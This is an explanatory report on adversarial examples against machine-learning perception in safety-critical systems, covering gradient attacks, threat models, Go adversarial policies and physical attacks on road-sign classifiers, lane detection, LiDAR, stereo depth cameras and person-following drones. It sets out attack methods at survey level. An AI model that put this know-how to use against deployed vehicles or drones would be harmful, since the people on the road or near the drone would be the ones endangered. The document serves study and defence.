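# Adversarial examples in safety-critical systems: the threat to deployment, and detection versus robustness training

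## What are adversarial examples, and what is a safety-critical system?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs. An attacker changes the pixel values so slightly that a person notices nothing, but a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Similar attacks exist for sound, video, text and computer files. Adversarial examples matter most in safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. The two main defences are to train the network to answer correctly even under attack, or to add a detector, which flags suspicious inputs so that the rest of the system can brake, stop or ask a person.

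Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. In the broad sense, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, it means any input that an attacker has built to cause a mistake. In the narrow sense, which most papers on defences assume, the attacker must make that input by slightly changing one that the model handled correctly. A spam email written from scratch to get past a filter is an adversarial example only in the broad sense. This report uses the broad sense and gives the size limit for results that hold only for small changes.

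### Spam filters, malware and photographs

The problem is older than the photographs that became famous in 2014. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. Those filters were linear classifiers, which gave each word a weight, added up the weights in a message and compared the total with a threshold. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe how easily an attacker can evade such a filter. The attacker misspells words that count heavily as spam and adds words typical of legitimate mail, starting with the words that have the largest weights so that the message stays readable.

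Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear models would resist such attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the attack, which could fool linear classifiers but was too simple to fool nonlinear ones.

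Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed how to use a classifier's gradient to evade it in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online in 2017. A classifier computes a score for each input, and the gradient shows how fast that score changes as each part of the input changes. An attacker can use it to alter a malicious file step by step so that its score falls, within some limit on the total change. The group tested this on detectors that count keywords in PDF files. Removing keywords tends to corrupt such a file, so they only added them. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker with no access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a copy of it on 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed harder to evade, because their score was so flat over large regions that the gradient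 gave no direction to follow. Adding a term to the attack that made each file more like harmless ones largely solved this problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the same discovery independently, and their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They were studying what deep networks had learned, not security, and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected the object or its background to alter visibly. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of pictures "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

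A small designed change can reduce a network's accuracy more than much larger random noise. On handwritten digits, a designed change averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

### How large is a change?

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If x is this list and δ is the attacker's change, the altered picture is x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, according to a chosen measure of size.

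Two distances dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as the typical ℓ∞ budget for images. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift every value in the picture by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full eight steps produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also allow the attacker to turn three values from 0 to full brightness and leave the other 3,069 alone.

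Neither distance matches human sight very well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a very large one by these measures, and that two pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look very different from each other. Researchers still use these distances because they make defences comparable. A model that fails within a tiny ℓ∞ budget is fragile, but it may still fail against a rotation or a sticker even if it passes that test.

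### The fast gradient sign method

Training a neural network means lowering its loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct label y. Normally the gradient of the loss tells the training program how to adjust the network's weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the picture instead. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

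x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every value in the image moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack requires only one gradient computation. For a linear two-class model, no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget raises the loss more.

A small calculation shows where the power comes from. Take a linear score over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture:

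score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

Let each weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 8/255. Changing one value by ε moves the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, which is nothing. But the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can make all 3,072 small pushes point the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each push. Most of them cancel, and the typical size of what remains (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

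√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The designed change shifts the score about 55 times as much as the random one, although both alter every value by the same amount. The attack changes the class of a picture whose score is 0.5 above the threshold, while random noise would have to shift the score by almost 29 times its typical amount to do the same. The gap widens with resolution. With the same weights and 150,528 inputs, the size of a 224 × 224 colour picture, the designed change shifts the score by about 47 and the random one by about 0.12.

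Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this arithmetic that high dimension and roughly linear behaviour are enough to produce adversarial examples. This explains why random noise, which almost never lines up with the weights, is a weak test of a classifier, and why even very simple models are vulnerable. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong after a change of 0.25 per pixel, though people can still read the altered digits easily. The same one-step attack made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels.

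The arithmetic also helps explain why adversarial examples built against one network can fool another, which Szegedy and colleagues had left open. They trained two networks on separate halves of their digit data. Examples built against the first, scaled up to an average change of 0.1, caused 43% error in the second, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If models learn similar weights from similar data, changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one should also cause errors in the other.

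It is less clear how far this carries over to deep networks, because they are not linear. The argument requires the network to behave almost linearly between the original picture and the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the opposite. The two pictures fell in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The attack still works, so the gradient evidently gives a useful direction even where the function bends, but near-linearity can't be the full reason. Goodfellow and colleagues had conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes that different models share.

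The toy score also doesn't show why training should produce weights that respond to patterns people can't see. People might be able to see some of these patterns with help. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that attacks had computed against many networks and found recognisable shapes, including a frog. The paper doesn't rule out other causes. In 2025, Rando and colleagues still described robustness to small bounded changes as "largely unsolved" and said the field had struggled even to fully understand why the weakness exists.

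### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A result about an attack or a defence is only as informative as its threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong output, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. It is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong output.

The attacker's knowledge matters more for judging how realistic an attack is. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can often submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some black-box methods need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final label; according to NIST, recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids most or all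 of those queries by building the example against a substitute model and then using it on the real one, as Biggio and colleagues did with their copied PDF detector. Cases in between, such as when an attacker knows the type of model but not its weights, are called gray-box. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific defence that the attacker knows about. Defences should be tested against adaptive attacks, because a real attacker who learns of a defence will try to work around it.

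What the attacker can change varies most from one application to the next. Someone who illegally restreams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, as long as viewers can follow the fight. A spammer can write anything that carries the advertisement. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to a mask can show the camera anything. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Attackers also have little reason to prefer the smallest change that works. An input that only just crosses the classifier's threshold fails if the defender moves the threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues had their attack push each file as far into the region classified as harmless as the limit on changes allowed.

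### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack within the budget. For the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, clean accuracy was 98.4%, and robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 was 1%. The robust accuracy figure is trustworthy because the attack used, the fast gradient sign method, finds the worst change for a linear model.

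Deep networks have no such shortcut, because finding the worst change within a budget is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore run the best attacks they have and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack can only lower that count, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure and is sometimes far above it.

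### Safety-critical systems

Pacemakers, infusion pumps, railway signals, car brakes, aircraft flight controls and nuclear reactor controls are all safety-critical. Their designers aim for failure rates far lower than is usual elsewhere in computing; a customary target is less than one death per billion hours of operation. No image classifier is nearly that reliable on its own, even when nobody is attacking it.

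Whether a component is safety-critical depends on its role, whatever its technology. An image classifier that sorts holiday photographs is harmless when it errs. The same network becomes part of a safety-critical system once its output helps to decide whether a car brakes or which patient a doctor examines first. Most of the early evidence on adversarial examples comes from systems that are not safety-critical by this standard. Spam filters and malware detectors face real, motivated attackers, but their failures usually lead to lost money and time. Classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs have no safety function.

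Safety-critical systems also differ in what they can do when something goes wrong. A faulty infusion pump can stop and alert a nurse, and the patient will normally be fine for the few minutes that takes. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a failing autopilot has to leave the plane in a state that a pilot can take over. A system's fallback is what it does when it treats its network's output as unreliable, and a detector is of little use without a good fallback.

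## Why do adversarial examples matter for deployment if the network is accurate?

Clean accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs. It predicts how often a network will err in use if the inputs resemble the test set and nobody has chosen them to exploit its weaknesses. An attacker does choose them that way. Even a network that is right 99.9% of the time gets some inputs wrong, and the attacker needs only one of those that can be put in front of the camera.

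Suppose 5,000 cars pass a stop sign in a day, all using the same network, which misreads signs 0.1% of the time. About five cars misread the stop sign. If an attacker then adds a sticker that fools the network half the time, about 2,500 cars misread the sign. If each car reads 1,000 signs that day, accuracy over all five million readings falls only from 99.9% to 99.85%. A manufacturer that monitors average accuracy could easily miss this drop, even though the extra errors all happen at one junction chosen by the attacker.

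A car can use its fallback only if something signals that the network is wrong. Low confidence is an unreliable signal because networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, for example, assigned wrong labels with near certainty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people also cannot always predict which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model.

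If every car in a fleet runs the same network, an input that fools one car will probably fool the rest. Using different networks gives only partial protection, because an attack designed for one network can transfer to another. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls transfer attacks the most realistic and threatening kind, since the attacker interacts with the real system only when delivering the attack. Such attacks undermine a common safety calculation that assumes networks err independently. Under that assumption, two networks that each err once in 1,000 readings would err together once in a million, but an attack that transfers between them can make both err on the same reading.

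An attack that fools a car once is less certain to keep fooling it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drew on full access to deployed software with millions of users. When they attacked vision systems with physical objects, the network's output varied a lot between video frames, and in some frames the attack had no effect. A car that compares frames may therefore recover from an attack that works on a single photograph.

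### Attackers, rare failures and human ability

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons to study how models behave under attack. The obvious one is to stop attackers, who will appear wherever they can gain from a model's errors, as spammers and malware writers clearly do. The researchers are less sure about self-driving cars, and say in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm them, which still leaves saboteurs who aren't after money.

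Adversarial examples also matter when no one is attacking the system, because searching for them can reveal rare failures that random testing would miss. A system that fails once in a billion trials is hard to tell from one that never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, and an engineer would need about three billion for a 95% chance. An attacker searches for the failure directly. If a strong attacker can't break the system, that is good evidence that chance won't break it either. An attacker's success is weaker evidence that the system will fail by chance, because the attacker may find an error too contrived to occur naturally.

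Carlini and colleagues also treat robustness as a measure of progress towards human ability. On some tasks, networks match or beat people on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reduce the networks' accuracy to random guessing or below. Although some adversarial pictures also fool people who see them only briefly, the gap suggests that networks and people reach their answers differently. This matters for deployment because a safety engineer who hears that a system is "better than a human driver" may assume that it will make the same kinds of mistakes as a human driver.

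### Errors under attack and errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial errors come from the same weakness as errors on noisy pictures, which any camera can produce.

Their argument begins with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in a picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry the picture across it, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. The error rate in noise, μ, therefore fixes the distance d from the clean picture to the nearest error:

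d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For an error rate of 1% it equals −2.33, so with noise of σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original picture. In a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A classifier that errs on 1% of these noisy pictures must therefore also err on a picture 24 times closer to the original.

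Ford and colleagues then measured real networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For most test pictures, the nearest error an attack could find was roughly where the linear formula predicted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that a network's function can bend many times between two pictures. The network's boundary can still be nearly flat. On this evidence, adversarial examples are about as close to the test pictures as the error rate in noise would suggest.

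Adversarial errors don't always occur where ordinary errors do. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, a network's ordinary errors lay near that boundary, on pictures that people also found hard. Its adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, often on easy pictures. So a low error rate on clean pictures doesn't mean that adversarial examples are rare or far from those pictures. But training on noisy pictures removed many of the adversarial errors on easy pictures, which fits Ford and colleagues' account.

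Defences against attackers help unevenly with bad weather and poor cameras. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. It did better than an ordinary network on noise and blur but worse on fog and low contrast. On the most severe loss of contrast it was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. A robust network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks but was no better than an ordinary one on noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that most methods for making networks robust gave no protection against the small changes between neighbouring video frames. Adversarial training was an exception, with networks scoring 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points higher on two video tests than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Robustness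 to attack is therefore useful evidence about how a network will handle noise, blur and jittery video, but a car maker would still have to test it in fog.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether adversarial examples will disappear as models improve, because programs have played it far better than any human for years. The opponent supplies the program's input by playing legal moves, so an attack doesn't require altering pixels. Such an attack is an adversarial example in the broad sense.

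In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. They trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. With a simple rule against such passes, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against this attack. Training against the patched program then produced a different attack, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

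The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs easily beat the attacking program. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Looking further ahead helped only somewhat. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, none of them had exploited the flaw.

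In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this defence to May 2024 and tried two more. The first was nine rounds of training that alternated between attacker and defender. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

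| Go program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring | 32 | 0% |
| The same | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 42% |
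| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally take back what it needs. The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, one retrained attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move but only 27% at 65,536. A fresh attack on the program that had been through nine rounds of training won 81% of games at 512 positions and 4% at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and most of the computing in the nine rounds went into finding new attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

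Go should be one of the easier cases for robustness, although Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The set of legal moves is narrow, and the programs have a large margin of skill and train by playing against an opponent. They still made blunders that an amateur would avoid. A high average score, even a superhuman one, doesn't limit how badly a system can do against someone who has studied it.

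### Would an attacker bother?

So far the argument has taken it for granted that the attacker would choose to fool the network. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that this is usually the best choice. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

- An indistinguishable change has to leave a given input looking exactly the same to a person.
- A content-preserving change can be obvious as long as the content survives, as with the cropped boxing match.
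- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks or sounds genuine, such as a television advertisement that hides a command to a voice assistant.
- A content-constrained input can be anything that carries the attacker's message or code, as spam and malware do.
- An unconstrained input can be anything at all, as with the stolen phone.

Most research on defences is closest to the indistinguishable case, for which the group found no compelling real example. In the best-known part of its critique, the group points out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

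They add that an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the network gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by lowering clean accuracy. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that for security the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. The right trade-off depends on how often attacks occur. In Goodfellow's example, one defence gains more accuracy under attack than it loses on ordinary inputs only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Attacks on road signs are surely much rarer than that. But the calculation counts every error equally, and 2,500 errors at one junction may do more harm than 2,500 scattered across a country.

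Later work from industry mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Evtimov and colleagues found that unsophisticated attacks on the deployed software were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, surveyed industry professionals, who considered cheap, visible attacks more dangerous than invisible ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises attacks that are called realistic but assume privileged access. In its example, an attack on a medical model would need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the model.

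There are good replies, but some are weaker than they seem. Soon afterwards, a real case emerged in which an attacker needs changes to be invisible. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network has to get particular advertisements past the blocker without users noticing any change, and it can study the blocker's code at leisure. This fits the standard rules exactly, but an advertisement that gets through does not hurt anyone.

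Secrecy matters more in safety-critical systems. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and can last longer. Drivers will report a fallen stop sign, while a sign that looks normal to people may stay up for weeks. Light also gives an attacker more control than a sticker. *SLAP* (2020) showed that an attacker with a projector could leave no trace and switch the attack on for chosen vehicles, which isn't possible with a fallen sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) did something similar with near-infrared light, which people can't see. Its remotely triggered attack had high success rates against 12 sign classifiers at up to 20 metres, though the researchers also propose a camera filter that blocks such light. These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not whether anyone has used them to harm people.

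*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) weakens another objection, that tiny changes stop working when a real camera captures them. Its attack reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero while keeping the changes within a small ℓ∞ bound. However, this result gives attackers no new reason to prefer tiny changes.

Carlini and colleagues defend the standard tests by arguing that a model that fails against small changes to its input will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Their point about one-in-a-billion failures also holds even if an attacker would rather knock over the sign than alter it.

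The critique defeats the claim that invisible changes are the main danger to deployed systems. But the gap between average and worst-case performance remains, and is even wider, because an attacker who can use bags, projectors and fake signs has more ways to cause an error than one limited to changing each pixel by eight brightness levels. For a particular product, a safety engineer has to ask what an attacker would gain by fooling the network rather than using an easier method, and what the system does when the network is confidently wrong. A sticker is much less dangerous to a car that slows down when its map shows a stop sign its camera doesn't detect than to one that relies on its camera alone.

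## How can vehicles, aircraft and robots be misled?

A digital attack changes the numbers a network receives, so the attacker controls every pixel. A physical attack changes something in the world that a sensor then captures, such as a sign, a road surface or the light on the back of a car. The attacker can't choose the camera's distance or angle, the weather or the background, and a printer will get some of the colours wrong. Many digital adversarial examples stop working once someone photographs them from a slightly different position.

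### Patterns that survive the camera

The standard solution is to build these changes into the search for the pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method expectation over transformation. Let x be the original object, x′ the altered one, and t one way in which a camera might see it, with a certain distance, angle and lighting. The attacker chooses a range of such views and looks for the x′ that maximises

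average of log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × average difference between t(x′) and t(x)

P is the probability the network gives the attacker's label, and both averages are taken over the chosen views. The second term keeps the object looking like the original, and λ sets the weight of that term. At each step, the program draws new random views and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most on average, so a pattern that works from only one angle scores badly. Fooling the network across a wider range of views usually requires a larger and more visible change.

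The group tested the method on a standard classifier whose internals it could access. Across 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 83.4% of random views. The group then 3D-printed two of its designs, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and recognised it as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 photographs and recognised it as a baseball in ten.

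### Road signs and lanes

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, meant to make a classifier read it as a particular speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They computed the stickers from photographs of real signs and simulated views, and shaped some of them like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them. They trained two classifiers themselves, one on US signs, with 91% accuracy on unaltered images, and one mostly on German signs, with 95.7%.

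The researchers tested the sign in two stages. First, they photographed it from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. Then they mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an image only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly under matching conditions.

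| Pattern | Classifier | Read as the chosen speed limit, fixed positions | Same, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full poster over the sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US | 67% | no result |
| Abstract stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the US classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit only 70% and 60% of the time, although the classifiers still mislabeled the sign 90% and 100% of the time.

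Cropping matters because a car first has to find the sign in a whole street scene, using an object detector (unrelated to the detectors that flag attacks). *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the danger on this ground. Eykholt and colleagues soon answered the objection with an improved attack on a popular object detector.

No car acted on any of these readings. How a car would act depends heavily on how its software combines frames. Suppose each frame has a 0.848 probability of being wrong, independently of the others, and the remaining frames are right. A majority vote over 11 frames would then be wrong more than 99% of the time. A car that stops after a single "stop" reading would miss the sign only about 16% of the time over the same 11 frames, but it would also stop more often for signs that aren't there. In *SoK* (2025), Zhang,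 Luo and colleagues traced sensor attacks from 121 papers through to the vehicle's behaviour and concluded that misread signs lead to a collision only in carefully arranged scenes, because there has to be something at the junction to hit.

Attacks on lane keeping are more direct, because the lane's position feeds straight into the steering. The attacker alters the road surface or the light falling on it, the network puts the lane in the wrong place, and the car steers towards that place. The car then takes its next picture from a worse position. *AD²* (2026) points out that errors can cascade in this way whenever a system's outputs affect its later inputs. The news site Red Hot Cyber reports that artificial shadows projected on the road made lane-detection systems swerve off the road more than 90% of the time at speeds above 10 mph. This figure is second-hand and deserves less weight than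 the sign results. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack on cars that draw their own lane map as they drive, in which one roadside flashlight or printed patch was enough to corrupt the map.

### LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker with a laser can add false echoes, making the software detect a car that isn't there, or drown out real ones, making it miss a pedestrian. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an attack that replays the points a real object produced in another LiDAR of the same model.

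Many vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this function on a real robot during a long drive and made it miscalculate its position. A car typically has less than a metre between its side and the lane marking, so even a modest position error can take it out of its lane.

Some attacks require no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to make objects appear in a LiDAR scan or disappear from it. Other groups have 3D-printed obstacles whose unusual shapes kept them from being detected.

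Making the vehicle do something dangerous is harder. A fake car has to appear close ahead to cause hard braking, but a real car at under 5 metres returns a dense cloud of points that is hard to imitate with current spoofing equipment. Newer sensors also vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false echoes easier to reject. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving ghost at medium range more practical. The vehicle's tracking software follows the ghost, its prediction software extends the ghost's path into the vehicle's own, and the vehicle brakes to avoid a collision predicted within a few seconds.

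Whether an attack on driving software works depends on details that laboratory copies of the software often leave out. In one physical experiment, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that the software predicted the parked car would move, which made the self-driving car brake needlessly. Zhang and colleagues object that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, may not make predictions for objects that are hardly moving. The same attack might therefore have no effect on a car running Apollo.

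### Depth from two cameras

Many drones, robots and cars measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways between them. This shift is the disparity, and it is larger for near objects:

depth = focal length × distance between the lenses ÷ disparity

In a stereo camera with lenses 12 cm apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 10 m away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the object is covered with stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the picture, each stripe in the left picture looks just like several stripes in the right one. If the software matches a stripe to the neighbour of the correct one, the disparity becomes 4.4 or 12.4 pixels, depending on the side, and the object seems to be 19.1 m or 6.8 m away.

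In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (September 2026) showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control quite finely how far away a real obstacle appears to a stereo camera. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their pictures. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or up to 12 m closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo pictures with LiDAR. The neural networks had a similar weakness to the conventional algorithms.

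The team then tried the attack in a driving setting by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made the perception system place part of that vehicle too close. Half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. The team also showed in CARLA, a driving simulator, that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 5.6 m in half a second. Sudden braking endangers whoever is behind. Making an obstacle seem 20 m farther away than it is could be worse, because the car would brake too late.

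The attacker can mislead the system with a small pattern in the right place, without needing the network's internals or any machine-learning optimisation. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that the same errors can also happen naturally, for instance with the regular bars of a fence.

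Existing defences did not stop the attack. The team's defence for conventional algorithms detects a repeating pattern by checking how similar the competing matches are, and keeps the software from choosing a wrong depth. For neural networks, the team changed the models to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed test site.

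In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture misled stereo networks in digital tests but worked poorly in the real world, so they optimised the intervals in the pattern too. This is compatible with the result from Bhupathiraju and colleagues if the spacing matters more than the texture, since they chose plain patterns to suit the way the camera works.

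### Where adversarial examples end

Stripes that make a car brake by misleading its depth estimate are an adversarial example if a neural network estimates the depth, but not if a conventional algorithm does, because the term covers only attacks on machine-learning models. This distinction is little help to the engineer who has to fix the problem, since the car brakes either way. It is more useful to ask whether the sensor's data still contain enough information to estimate the depth correctly.

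Stickers on a stop sign can make a network misread it, even though the camera records the sign accurately. A person looking at the recording would still read "stop", so a better network could too. A laser attack on LiDAR adds false points to the data before any network receives them. If those points match the points from a real car well enough, even a perfect network would report a car. Training can't fix that, so the remedy has to come from the sensor, for example through unpredictable pulse timing, or from another sensor that detects no car.

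The stripes fall between these cases. Both pictures are accurate, but near the stripes they fit several depths equally well, so the software would have to use other clues, such as the car's apparent size. *DoubleStar* (2021) exploited a related weakness by using two bright lights to produce glare in a stereo camera. The software matched one glare spot with the other as if they were a single object, and detected a nearby obstacle that didn't exist. An attacker can also tamper with the camera itself. He, Zhuang and colleagues did this in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) by scratching the lens.

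Attackers can combine the two approaches. Faking a whole object with a laser takes many false points, but a few can be enough if the attacker optimises their positions against the network. Zhang and colleagues describe another attack, in which a printed patch is harmless until sound waves disturb the camera's stabiliser. Retraining the network on patched pictures would address the patch but not the interference with the stabiliser.

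### Drones and aircraft

Some drones follow a person automatically. A network draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone moves to keep the box centred and the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this rule with a printed umbrella. When the person opens it, the box shrinks to a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had walked away. If the box shrinks to half its size, the drone ends up at about half its original distance, where someone can catch it with a net or hit it. The attacker might be a criminal evading the police or someone being stalked.

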